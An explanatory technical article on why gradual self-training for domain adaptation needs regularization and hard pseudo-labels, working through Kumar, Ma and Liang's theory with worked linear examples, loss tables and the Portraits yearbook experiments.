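# Why self-training needs regularization and hard pseudo-labels to follow a gradual shift

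## Self-training on data that drifts

Self-training teaches a classifier from unlabelled examples. A first model learns from a limited set of examples with true labels. It then predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for new examples, and the next model trains on these labels as if they were true. The method is cheap because raw data usually cost far less than human labelling. It also suits classifiers already in use on inputs that change over time. For example, sensors age, road conditions change around self-driving cars, and the neural signals that reach a brain–machine interface drift within a day.

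In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied when self-training can keep a classifier accurate under a gradual shift, a sequence of data distributions in which each differs only slightly from the one before, though the first and last may differ greatly. They proved that self-training can work, but showed that it can fail without either regularization or hard pseudo-labels, no matter how small the steps are or how much data there is. Regularization limits how freely a model may fit its labels. A hard pseudo-label names a single class, while a soft one gives a probability for each class.

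Their main real-world example is a set of American school photographs known as Portraits. For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 949 digitized high school yearbooks and kept the 37,921 front-facing senior portraits, taken between 1905 and 2013 at 115 schools in 26 states. They sorted the pictures into male and female with an automatic classifier and paid online workers to settle the difficult cases, so the "true" labels come partly from a machine. The format of the portraits hardly changes over the century, but the students do. Smiles grew broader from the 1900s to the 1950s, and women smiled more than men throughout. The finger waves of the 1930s gave way to the pin curls of the 1940s and the bobs and winged flips of the 1960s. The student population also changed, as the share of American 18-year-olds who finished high school rose from less than a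 tenth in the early 1900s to almost half by the end of the 1960s.

Kumar and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell male from female students in photographs. They sorted the photographs by date and trained the network on labelled images from the first 2,000, which run from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on held-out photographs from the same years, but only about 75% accurate on 2,000 photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on these later photographs raised accuracy only to 77%, while self-training through 14,000 unlabelled photographs from 1935 to 1969 raised it to 84%.

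### The setting and the algorithm

Let $P_0$ be the source domain, a distribution over pairs of an input $x$ (a list of $d$ numbers, such as pixel intensities) and a label $y$, which is $-1$ or $+1$. The intermediate domains $P_1, \dots, P_{T-1}$ lead to the target domain $P_T$, where the model needs to be accurate. The learner receives labelled examples from $P_0$ and only unlabelled examples from every later domain. A model with parameters $\theta$ turns an input into a score $M_\theta(x)$. The sign of the score is the predicted class, and its absolute value is the model's confidence. The rule that connects inputs to labels can change from one domain to the next, so each domain may have a different best classifier.

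Gradual self-training then runs as follows.

1. Train a model $\theta_0$ on the labelled source examples.
2. Take the next batch of unlabelled examples and let the current model label each one.
3. Drop the 10% of the batch on which the model is least confident.
4. Train the model, with regularization, on the examples that remain and their pseudo-labels.
5. Move on to the next batch, and repeat until the target domain.

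On Portraits a batch holds 2,000 photographs, so the model passes through seven intermediate batches. The theory leaves out the third step and treats the fourth as an exact minimization. If $S$ is a batch of unlabelled examples and $\ell$ a loss function, which charges a penalty for a score that fits a label badly, then one round of self-training is

$$\mathrm{ST}(\theta, S) = \arg\min_{\theta' \in \Theta} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x_i \in S} \ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x_i),\, \mathrm{sign}(M_\theta(x_i))\big).$$

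The old model $\theta$ supplies the labels, and the new model $\theta'$ is the member of the permitted family $\Theta$ that fits them best. The full procedure repeats this step, with $\theta_t = \mathrm{ST}(\theta_{t-1}, S_t)$ for $t = 1, \dots, T$. With unlimited data, an expectation over the distribution $P_t$ replaces the average over the batch. True labels are used once, to train $\theta_0$, so they affect the final model only through the models in between.

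Self-training is much older than its use on drifting data. In 1965, Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine that learned by "using its own output instead of a teacher". He found that the machine does not converge to the ideal filter for the pattern but performs almost as well in any practical case. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, cites Scudder's paper and a 1975 paper by McLachlan as the early sources. The term "pseudo-label" came into use with deep learning. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, gave each unlabelled image the class that the network currently thought most probable and trained on labelled and unlabelled images together. With 600 labelled handwritten digits, this cut the network's test error from 8.57% to 5.03%.

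In that tradition the unlabelled data come from the same distribution as the labelled data. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which starts from a fixed pool of unlabelled examples. It pseudo-labels the examples on which the model's confidence passes a threshold, adds them to the labelled set, retrains on both, and repeats until the pool is empty or no remaining example passes. The original labels stay in the training set throughout, whereas under gradual shift they are dropped because the source examples no longer resemble the current data. Several groups had proposed practical methods for gradually changing data before 2020, but Kumar and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to give a theory of the problem. Wang, Zhao and Li (2022) later built on their algorithm to give a sharper analysis in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*.

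### Labels and losses

The objective above uses hard labels, because $\mathrm{sign}(M_\theta(x))$ is either $-1$ or $+1$. A soft label is the score passed through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. A score of 0.4 becomes a probability of about 0.60 for the positive class, and a score of 4 becomes about 0.98. The hard label is $+1$ in both cases. Sharpening pushes a soft label towards a hard one, commonly by dividing the score by a number called the temperature before applying the sigmoid. At a temperature of 0.1, the score of 0.4 also becomes about 0.98. As the temperature falls to zero, the soft label becomes the hard label. Kumar and colleagues call this limit "label sharpening".

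The natural loss for a soft label is the logistic loss, also called log loss or cross-entropy. If the old model gives the positive class probability $p$ and the new model gives it $p'$, the loss is

$$-\,p \log p' - (1-p)\log(1-p').$$

(The formula in Kumar and colleagues lacks the minus signs, which a quantity to be minimized needs; Lee has them.) For a hard label $y$ the expression simplifies to $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y\,M_{\theta'}(x)$ is the new model's score counted as positive when it agrees with the label. The theory uses two other losses, which depend on $m$ alone:

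$$\text{hinge: } h(m) = \max(1-m,\, 0), \qquad \text{ramp: } r(m) = \min(h(m),\, 1).$$

Both losses are zero when the model agrees with the label by a score of at least 1, and positive when it agrees by a smaller score. They differ on points that the model gets wrong.

| Score in favour of the label, $m$ | Hinge loss | Ramp loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
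| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.31 |
| −10 | 11 | 1 | 10.00 |

Self-training produces some wrong labels, and under the hinge loss a single badly mislabelled point can outweigh ten ordinary ones. The ramp loss caps each point's loss at 1, and Kumar and colleagues need that cap for their guarantee. However, the ramp loss is hard to minimize, while the hinge loss is convex for linear models, so any local minimum is a global one, and it tends to work better in practice. Kumar and colleagues trained their neural networks with cross-entropy, so their experiments test the lessons of the theory but not its exact assumptions.

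The unlabeled loss is a model's ramp loss on hard labels it assigned itself, so computing it requires no true labels. Each label matches the sign of the model's score, so $m$ is always $|M_\theta(x)|$ and the loss is the average of $r(|M_\theta(x)|)$. Only points with a score between $-1$ and $1$ contribute, so the loss measures how many points lie near the decision boundary, where the score is zero.

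### Regularization and margin

In ordinary supervised learning, regularization keeps a model from memorizing chance features of a small sample. It can be a penalty added to the loss, as in Amini and colleagues' self-training objective, or a hard limit on the parameters. The networks for Portraits used dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step, and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs.

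The theory is easiest to follow for a linear model, whose score is $M(x) = w^\top x + b$ for a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Regularization here means a bound on the length of the weights, $\|w\|_2 \le R$. The margin of a point is its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side, which equals its score in favour of the true label divided by $\|w\|_2$. The hinge or ramp loss on a point is zero only when that score is at least 1, which means the margin is at least $1/R$. With $R = 1$, the model can therefore reach zero loss on a point only by keeping the boundary at least one unit away from it. With $R = 10$ a tenth of a unit is enough, and with no bound any positive distance is enough. In the conference version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to non-linear models whose score changes by at most $R$ per unit of distance in the input.

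### What counts as a small shift

The margin is a distance between points and a boundary, so it pays to measure the shift as a distance too. Kumar and colleagues use the Wasserstein-infinity distance. Imagine rearranging the distribution $P$ into the distribution $Q$ by moving each point somewhere, and record the longest move that anyone has to make. The distance is the smallest value this longest move can have:

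$$W_\infty(P, Q) = \inf_{f:\, f_\# P = Q} \; \sup_{x} \, \|f(x) - x\|_2,$$

where $f_\# P = Q$ means that the map $f$ carries $P$ onto $Q$. The shift size $\rho$ between two domains is the larger of the two distances obtained by doing this for the positive and the negative class separately. A shift counts as gradual when $\rho < 1/R$. The theory also assumes that the share of each class stays constant, which is not true of Portraits, where the proportion of women varies over the years.

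Two experiments with rotated digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten numerals, illustrate the definition. In one, every image rotates 3 degrees further at each step, reaching 60 degrees after twenty steps. A stroke ten pixels from the centre moves about half a pixel per step, which slightly alters the intensities along its edges. Every image changes at each step, but only slightly, so $\rho$ is small.

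In the other, digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees replace digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, a twentieth of them at each of twenty steps, with no angles in between. At each step, nineteen images in twenty could stay where they are, but the remaining one has to cross the whole gap, which moves a stroke ten pixels from the center by about nine pixels. Because $W_\infty$ measures the longest move, $\rho$ is large at every step. An average of the moves would miss this large shift, and so would total variation, which measures how much probability two distributions place differently. Total variation is at most 0.05 for each of these steps, yet it is close to its maximum of 1 for the 3-degree rotation, where consecutive domains have almost no images in common.

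Self-training is limited by the farthest that any example moves between steps. A digit that has turned by 3 degrees still resembles one that the model classified correctly a step earlier, but a digit that arrives at 57 degrees resembles nothing in the previous batch, so its pseudo-label is close to a guess. In the experiment, gradual self-training through the mixed domains did no better than self-training directly on the target. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the method helps when most of the distribution moves a little, and may not when a small part of it moves a lot. Real drift can be of either kind. Smiles that widen year by year resemble the rotating digits, while a new hairstyle that a few students adopt overnight is closer to the mixed-in ones. Nobody has measured $\rho$ on the Portraits photographs.

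Suppose, though, that the shift is gradual in the strict sense, meaning that the source model classifies nearly every point of $P_0$ correctly with a margin of $1/R$, and no point moves as far as $1/R$ between $P_0$ and $P_1$. Then hardly any point can cross the boundary, and nearly all the pseudo-labels on $P_1$ are true. With unlimited data, the next round of training looks like ordinary supervised learning with a few wrong labels, which learning algorithms handle well. The same reasoning seems to apply at $P_2$ and at every later step, yet self-training can still fail. Amini and colleagues hint at the problem in the older literature, where they remark that a model which pseudo-labels its whole unlabelled pool at once and retrains on it performs no differently from before. The labels in that case may be almost all correct, but the model gains nothing from them.

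## Why an unregularized model, or one taught with soft labels, can stand still

Two points per domain are enough to produce the failure. In a worked example by Kumar and colleagues, the positive class is at $(1, 1)$ in the source domain, $(1, \tfrac13)$ in the intermediate domain and $(1, -\tfrac13)$ in the target domain. In each domain, the negative class is at the negative of that point, and each class makes up half of the data. The true label is always the sign of the first coordinate. The sign of the second coordinate matches the label in the source and intermediate domains but is the opposite of the label in the target domain.

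Suppose the source model has weights $w = (0,1)$ and constant $b = 0$, so its score on a point is the point's second coordinate. The table lists only the positive point, because the negative point always gets the opposite score and the same loss.

| Domain | Positive point | Score of $w=(0,1)$ | Prediction | Ramp loss on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | $(1, 1)$ | 1 | right | 0 |
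| Intermediate | $(1, \tfrac13)$ | 1/3 | right | 2/3 |
| Target | $(1, -\tfrac13)$ | −1/3 | wrong | 1 |

This shift meets every condition of the theory. With $R = 1$, the source model has a margin of $1/R = 1$ on both source points. Each point moves 2/3 per step, which is less than $1/R$. The class proportions stay constant, and a single classifier, $w = (1,0)$, has zero loss in all three domains.

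Self-training directly on the target domain cannot repair the source model. Both of its pseudo-labels there are wrong, so any new model that fits them, such as $w = (-1, 0)$ with zero loss, makes the same two errors. In the intermediate domain, however, both pseudo-labels are right, and a model trained on them could reach $w = (1, 0)$, which classifies the target domain correctly. Self-training can therefore succeed only if training on the intermediate domain moves the boundary.

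Among linear classifiers that separate the two source points, the one with the largest margin has weights in the direction $(1,1)$, not $(0,1)$, and it is right in all three domains. Kumar and colleagues note that a simple extension of the example defeats this classifier too. For example, if the second coordinate of the positive point keeps falling by 2/3 per step, it reaches $-\tfrac53$ in the fifth domain, where weights of $(1,1)$ misclassify the point with a score of $-\tfrac23$.

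### Hard labels without a limit on the weights

On the intermediate domain, the source model matches its own hard labels with a margin of only 1/3, so its ramp loss is 2/3. Multiplying the weights by three gives $w = (0,3)$, which scores 1 on the positive point and −1 on the negative one and so reaches the minimum ramp loss of zero. But the decision boundary is still the line where the second coordinate is zero, so the new model makes the same prediction as the old one on every input and gets both target points wrong.

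The same trick works for any linear model and any finite batch $S$ with no example exactly on the boundary. Kumar and colleagues multiply both the weights and the constant by a factor $\alpha$. The loss of the scaled model on the old model's hard labels is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} r\big(\alpha\,|w^\top x + b|\big),$$

which is the scaled model's unlabeled loss. Now choose

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\min_{x \in S} |w^\top x + b|}.$$

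Every term inside $r$ is then at least 1, so the loss is zero and the scaled model is a minimizer. Since $\alpha$ is positive, the scaled score always has the same sign as the old one. (Kumar and colleagues state the result as if the two models gave equal scores. Their proof shows equal signs, which is all that the argument needs.)

The same proof works for the hinge loss, which is also zero at scores of 1 or more. Under the logistic loss, no finite $\alpha$ makes the loss zero, but the loss approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows, so scaled copies of the old model can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. Neural networks can be scaled in the same way. The network that Kumar and colleagues trained on Portraits ends in a single linear layer, and multiplying that layer's weights and biases by $\alpha > 1$ raises the network's confidence without changing its predictions.

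A norm bound of $R = 1$ rules out the weights $(0,3)$, so the model can lower its loss only by changing the direction of its weights.

More data do not help, because the old model supplies every label in self-training and so agrees with all of them, however large the batch is. In ordinary supervised learning, labels come from outside and can contradict the current model, so a large enough sample rules out most wrong boundaries. In the worked example, the two points are already the whole distribution, and an infinite sample would only repeat them. If a distribution has points arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite $\alpha$ gives exactly zero ramp loss, but the average loss still falls towards zero as $\alpha$ grows.

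Extra data can even keep the new model closer to the old one. If 2,000 inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and the old model calls everything above 0.1 positive, a new threshold that agrees with all the pseudo-labels has to lie between the same two neighbouring inputs as the old one. It therefore cannot move by more than a thousandth, or by more than a ten-thousandth with 20,000 inputs. A new boundary has room to move only where the data leave a gap, as they do between the two points of the worked example.

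### Soft labels

Soft labels block the scaling trick, because tripling the model's scores would move its probabilities away from the old ones. But with soft labels, the old model itself minimizes the self-training loss, so training can leave it unchanged.

The log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that if an event has probability $p$, a forecaster's expected loss is smallest when the forecast is exactly $p$. To see this, fix the old model's probability $p$ and differentiate the log loss with respect to the new model's probability $p'$. The derivative is

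$$\frac{p' - p}{p'(1-p')},$$

which is negative when $p'$ is below $p$ and positive when it is above. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at $p' = p$. The old model attains this minimum on every input at once, so it also minimizes the average over any batch or distribution. Kumar and colleagues draw the conclusion for every model family. Nothing in the proof requires the model to be linear, the data to be finite or the old model to be accurate.

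In the worked example, the source model gives the positive intermediate point a probability of $\sigma(1/3) \approx 0.58$, and its log loss on its own soft labels is about 0.68. This is the entropy of the labels, which comes from the source model's own uncertainty, so no new model can achieve a lower loss. The weights $(0,3)$, which were optimal for the hard labels, have a higher loss of about 0.73 on the soft labels.

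The old model need not be the only minimizer of the soft-label loss. Any model that gives the same scores as the old one at the data points also has the lowest possible loss, and when the data are two opposite points, many models do this. Here the condition is $w_1 + w_2/3 = 1/3$ with $b = 0$, so every weight vector of the form $(u,\, 1 - 3u)$ is a minimizer. Setting $u = 0$ gives the old model, while $u = 1/3$ gives $(\tfrac13, 0)$, which ignores the second coordinate. On the positive target point these models score $2u - \tfrac13$, so those with $u > 1/6$ are right on the target domain and those with $u < 1/6$ are wrong, even though all have the same soft-label loss.

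This freedom disappears when the data points do not all lie in one hyperplane. If a linear logistic model then matches the old scores at every point, $(w' - w)^\top x + (b' - b) = 0$ for each of them, so $w' = w$ and $b' = b$. This can happen with few examples. One of Kumar and colleagues' synthetic datasets has 100 input dimensions and 500 unlabelled examples in each intermediate domain. They trained a logistic regression on it with a penalty on the weights. Without the penalty, the old model would be the unique minimizer of the soft-label loss in every round.

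The same fact is useful in knowledge distillation, where engineers want a "student" model to copy a "teacher" and train it on the teacher's soft outputs, usually to compress a large model into a small one. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, analysed a linear student with no constant term that learns by gradient descent from zero weights. They proved that once the number of examples reaches the number of input dimensions, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. With fewer examples, it learns the projection of those weights onto the directions that the examples span. Exact copying defeats the purpose of gradual self-training, because the teacher is the out-of-date model that the training is meant to replace.

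Phuong and Lampert's second case shows how a student taught with soft labels can depart from its teacher. They assume inputs drawn from a continuous distribution, which the two-point domain is not, but the reasoning carries over. Every gradient step is a multiple of $(1, \tfrac13)$, so a student that starts at zero stays on the line in that direction. It ends at $(0.3, 0.1)$, the only point on the line that matches the teacher's scores. This model classifies both target points correctly, with a score of about 0.27 on the positive one. The student has dropped $(-0.3, 0.9)$, the part of the old weights that has no effect on scores in the intermediate domain, and that part made the source model fail on the target domain. This is partly luck, since in another example the discarded part could have been the useful one.

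### Training from the old weights

The model a learner reaches depends on where training starts and how it proceeds, as well as on which models minimize the loss. Kumar and colleagues' published algorithm trains one model on successive batches, so each round starts from the previous round's weights. Soft and hard labels have very different effects from that starting point.

With soft labels, an unregularized model does not change. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the new score $z'$ is $\sigma(z') - p$, and at the start of the round $\sigma(z')$ equals $p$ on every example. The gradient is therefore exactly zero on each example, so training on small random batches makes no difference. By the chain rule, the same holds for a neural network. Movement has to come from another source, such as a penalty on the weights, which adds its own gradient. Dropout, which Kumar and colleagues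 used on Portraits, also makes the gradient nonzero, because the network trains without some of the units it used to produce the labels.

With hard labels, the gradient of the logistic loss on an example $x$ with pseudo-label $y$ is

$$-\,\sigma(-m)\; y\,x, \qquad m = y\,(w^\top x + b).$$

This is never zero for a nonzero $x$, because $\sigma(-m)$ is positive however well the model fits the label. On the intermediate domain, $y\,x$ equals $(1,\tfrac13)$ for both points, so every step of gradient descent pushes the weights in that direction, and the pulls on the constant cancel. After some training the weights are

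$$w = (0,1) + s\,(1, \tfrac13)$$

for some $s$ that keeps growing. The score on the positive target point is then $\tfrac89 s - \tfrac13$, which is positive once $s$ exceeds 3/8. At the start $\sigma(-\tfrac13)$ is about 0.42, so a single step with a learning rate of 1 gives $s \approx 0.42$ and a model that is right on the whole target domain. With a learning rate of 0.1 it takes eleven steps.

The scaling argument shows that a model which never moves its boundary can be optimal, so the objective alone does not guarantee that the model will adapt. But the argument does not show that gradient descent will settle on such a model. In the worked example, gradient descent never moves along $(0,1)$, so it never reaches $(0,3)$.

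Even the hinge and ramp losses, whose gradients vanish once every score reaches 1, produce a useful model here. Gradient descent with small steps moves the weights along the same line and stops when the score on $(1,\tfrac13)$ reaches 1, at $s = 0.6$ and $w = (0.6, 1.2)$. The table compares this model with the others.

| Weights | How they arise | Ramp loss on hard labels | Log loss on soft labels | Score on target point $(1,-\tfrac13)$ |
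|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | source model | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.33 |
| $(0,3)$ | source model scaled up | 0 | 0.73 | −1 |
| $(0.6,1.2)$ | hinge or ramp loss, from the source model | 0 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| $(1,0)$ | right in all three domains | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| $(0.3,0.1)$ | soft labels, from zero | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Both losses depend only on the score at the intermediate points, so each takes the same value whether the model is right or wrong on the target domain.

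Whether training reaches $(0.6,1.2)$ depends on where it starts. A source model of $(0,3)$ would make exactly the same predictions as $(0,1)$, but its scores on the intermediate domain would already be 1 and −1. Its hinge or ramp loss would be zero, so it would learn nothing and then get the whole target domain wrong. A theorem in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) shows a similar dependence for models trained with true labels on one separable task after another. When a vanishingly small penalty ties each model to its predecessor, the direction of the new weights is found by moving the old weights the shortest distance that gives every new example a margin of at least 1. This rule moves $(0,1)$ to $(0.6,1.2)$ but leaves $(0,3)$ unchanged, because those weights already satisfy the condition.

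### The drift towards a larger margin

The logistic loss never stops pushing, and for linear models it is known where it pushes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent on the logistic loss with no regularization, on data that some linear classifier separates perfectly. The loss then has no minimizer, since longer weights always lower it a little further, and the weights grow without limit. Their direction, though, settles down. From any starting point, and with a small enough learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

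$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \text{a remainder that grows at most like } \log\log t,$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. This is the direction of the largest margin, the same solution that a support vector machine computes. Theorists call such a tendency implicit bias or implicit regularization, because it comes from the training procedure and appears nowhere in the objective.

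Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks roughly like $e^{-m}$ as its score $m$ grows. As the weights lengthen, all scores grow, and the examples with the smallest scores come to contribute most of the gradient. The weights therefore grow mostly in the directions of these examples, which are the ones nearest the boundary. This moves the boundary away from them until the nearest examples on the two sides are equally far from it.

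Self-training with hard pseudo-labels fits the theorem's assumptions well because the old model always separates the batch it labeled. The theorem is for models without a constant $b$. It still applies if $b$ is treated as one more weight, though the solution then also penalizes $b$ and can differ slightly from the usual largest-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues use their result to explain why it can help to keep training after a classifier reaches zero training error. Hard-label self-training starts at zero training error, so any change in its predictions has to come from this continued training.

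For the intermediate domain, $\hat w$ is $(0.9, 0.3)$, in the direction of $(1,\tfrac13)$. The source weights $(0,1)$ point about 72 degrees away from it and must turn to within 53 degrees to classify the target domain correctly. One step with a learning rate of 1 is enough for that, but the angle is still about 8 degrees after a thousand steps and about 4 degrees after a million. Soudry and colleagues proved this slow convergence. The error in direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps.

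Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, examined the fast early part of this path, measuring alignment by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the largest margin. Bao proved that gradient descent reaches a moderate alignment much sooner than the older rate suggests, and gave a matching lower bound for small learning rates. If the inputs are scaled to a length of at most 1 and the largest margin is $\gamma$, the guarantee covers cosines only up to about $\gamma$ in general and about $\sqrt\gamma$ for favourable data, or 0.1 and 0.31 when the margin is 0.1. Still, following a shift may need only partial alignment. In the worked example, the cosine has to rise from 0.32 to 0.6.

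The length of the starting weights matters more than any of these rates. A source model $(0,k)$ makes the same predictions for every positive $k$, but its score on the intermediate points is $k/3$, and $s$ has to exceed $3k/8$ before the target predictions change. With a larger $k$, $s$ therefore has to grow more, and the gradient that moves it is much smaller. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent takes one step from $(0,1)$, seven from $(0,3)$ and about 1,600 from $(0,10)$. Bao's upper bound on the time to partial alignment also grows exponentially with the length of the starting weights.

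Unregularized training also produces long weights. As long as the model's predictions match all its pseudo-labels, every gradient step lengthens the weights, and nothing shortens them between batches. The model therefore responds more and more slowly to each new domain. Unlike a soft-label model, it still moves, but the movement can be hard to see over a fixed number of passes through a batch. On Portraits, Kumar and colleagues trained for 20 passes per batch.

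Changing the optimizer can remove much of this delay. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent closes the gap to the largest margin at a rate of $1/\log t$, and normalized gradient descent at a rate of $1/t$. The normalized method divides each gradient by its length, so its steps do not shrink with the loss. From $(0,10)$, it would need four steps with a learning rate of 1, compared with about 1,600 for plain gradient descent. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, may head in a different direction. Soudry and colleagues had already warned that Adam changes the bias, and later results show that the outcome depends on a small constant that Adam uses to prevent division by zero. If the constant stays fixed, Adam ends at the same direction as gradient descent. Without it, Adam maximizes a margin in which the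 size of the weights is measured by the largest single weight. On the intermediate domain that direction is $(1,1)$, which is also correct on the target domain.

Whatever the optimizer, this drift happens only if there is a gap in the data. If the old boundary runs through densely packed examples, an unregularized linear model barely moves. For the 2,000 evenly spaced inputs on a line, the largest-margin threshold is between the two inputs on either side of the old threshold, so gradient descent ends up almost exactly where it began. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm discards the least confident tenth of the batch, which widens the gap. But the discarded inputs extend about equally far on both sides of the old threshold, so the middle of the wider gap is still close to it.

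One result suggests that gradient descent can cope with a sequence of tasks, but it relies on conditions that a gradual shift does not provide. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) trained a linear classifier without regularization for a fixed number of steps on each task, carrying the weights over to the next. They proved that if a single classifier can solve all the tasks, the direction of the weights converges to that of the largest-margin classifier for all the tasks combined, even though training on any one task favours that task's own direction. In their setting, the tasks recur, either in a cycle or at random, and every label is true.

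Gradual self-training uses each domain once, with pseudo-labels from the model trained on the previous domain. If the weights in the worked example have not turned far enough when the target domain arrives, both of the target's pseudo-labels are wrong. Gradient descent then moves the weights along $(-1, \tfrac13)$ towards the largest margin for the wrong labels, and more training only makes the model more confident in its errors.

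## How a bounded norm and a margin make the model follow the shift

A limit on the length of the weights rules out scaling, and in the worked example that is enough to make the model turn. Let every model satisfy $\|w\|_2 \le 1$ and, for the moment, have no constant $b$. The source model labels both intermediate points, $\pm(1,\tfrac13)$, correctly, so a new model has zero ramp loss on them exactly when

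$$w_1 + \tfrac13 w_2 \ge 1.$$

The norm bound gives $w_1 \le \sqrt{1-w_2^2}$, so $w_2$ has to satisfy $\sqrt{1-w_2^2} \ge 1-\tfrac13 w_2$. Squaring both sides and collecting terms leaves $w_2\,(\tfrac{10}{9}w_2 - \tfrac23) \le 0$, which puts $w_2$ between 0 and 0.6. The zero-loss models fill a thin sliver between the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, and on the positive target point they score

$$w_1 - \tfrac13 w_2 = \left(w_1 + \tfrac13 w_2\right) - \tfrac23 w_2 \;\ge\; 1 - 0.4 = 0.6.$$

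They all therefore classify the whole target domain correctly. Adding a constant term $b$ doesn't change this, because the two intermediate points would then require $w_1 + \tfrac13 w_2 + b \ge 1$ and $w_1 + \tfrac13 w_2 - b \ge 1$, and any nonzero $b$ makes the condition on the weights stricter.

The source model $(0,1)$ still satisfies the norm bound, but its loss is 2/3, so it is no longer a minimizer. The weights must turn by at least 53 degrees to reach zero loss.

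In the source domain, the old model had a margin of 1. The first step of the drift brought the points within 1/3 of its boundary. Its predictions were still right, but a second step of the same size would carry the points across. Retraining under the norm bound restores a distance of 1 before that step comes. The same argument applies if the drift continues past the target domain. The retrained model is still right in the fifth domain, where the largest-margin classifier for the source data fails.

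### The one-step bound

Kumar and colleagues extended this reasoning to models that make some errors and to batches of limited size. Suppose a model $\theta$ with norm bound $R$ has ramp loss $L_r(\theta,P)$ on a domain $P$. The next domain $Q$ has the same class proportions and lies at a shift size $\rho < 1/R$. Let $\alpha^*$ be the lowest ramp loss that any model within the norm bound could reach on $Q$ if it had the true labels, and let $B$ be a bound on the root-mean-square length of the inputs. If $\theta'$ is the result of self-training on $n$ unlabelled examples from $Q$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

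$$L_r(\theta',Q) \;\le\; 2\beta + \alpha^* + s_n, \qquad \text{where } \beta = \frac{L_r(\theta,P)}{1-\rho R}.$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper limit on the share of wrong pseudo-labels, so the old loss enters the bound with a factor of $2/(1-\rho R)$. The last term is the sampling error,

$$s_n = \frac{4BR}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

We can illustrate the proof with $\rho R = 0.5$ and a loss of 1% on the old domain.

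1. Few points lie near the old boundary. A point that scores at most $\rho R$ in favour of its true label has a ramp loss of at least $1-\rho R$. If the average loss is 1%, at most $0.01/0.5 = 2\%$ of the points can have a score that low.
2. Only those points can cross the boundary. Moving a point by a distance $\rho$ changes its score by at most $\|w\|_2\,\rho \le \rho R$. Points that scored more than 0.5 therefore stay on the correct side, and at most 2% of the pseudo-labels on $Q$ are wrong.
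3. Some permitted model fits the pseudo-labels well. The best model for $Q$ has loss $\alpha^*$ on the true labels. Changing 2% of the labels raises its average loss by at most two percentage points, because the ramp loss charges no point more than 1.
4. Retraining finds a model that fits the pseudo-labels at least as well, up to a sampling error. Replacing the pseudo-labels by the true labels can again cost two points, in case the new model has learned the wrong ones.

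So the new loss is at most 4% plus $\alpha^*$ plus the sampling term. The 2 in the theorem comes from counting the wrong labels twice, in the third and fourth steps.

The published paper's lemma on wrong pseudo-labels misstates the bound as $2/(1-\rho R)$ times the old loss. Its proof establishes $1/(1-\rho R)$, which is the factor the theorem requires. With the larger factor, the final bound would be $4/(1-\rho R)$ times the old loss, or 8% in the example.

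If the classes are separable with margin $1/R$, the data are unlimited and the starting loss is zero, then every term is zero and the loss stays zero for any number of steps. Otherwise, the first term is at least twice the old loss at each step, and these factors multiply over successive steps.

The sampling term is large for realistic batches. With $BR = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 0.15 for 2,000 examples, the batch size on Portraits. It falls below 0.01 only at about 450,000 examples. The theorem explains why self-training can follow a shift, but it does not predict the accuracy of any of Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

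The bound also depends on the farthest that any point moves. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, criticize this choice because the Wasserstein-infinity distance can become unbounded, which makes it less robust than distances based on average moves. The proof still works if a fraction $\eta$ of the points moves farther than $\rho$, but up to an extra fraction $\eta$ of the pseudo-labels may be wrong, so the bound rises by $2\eta$. If 20 students in a batch of 2,000 had an unprecedented hairstyle, the bound would rise by two percentage points.

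### A different job from preventing overfitting

The norm bound $R$ appears in two places in the theorem. In the sampling term, it limits how closely a model can fit the noise in a small sample, and that term shrinks as $n$ grows. In the factor $2/(1-\rho R)$, it sets the margin that protects the pseudo-labels from the next step of the shift. That factor does not contain $n$, so the margin is needed however much data there is. Kumar and colleagues tested this on rotated digits and found that the benefit of regularization hardly shrank as the sample grew.

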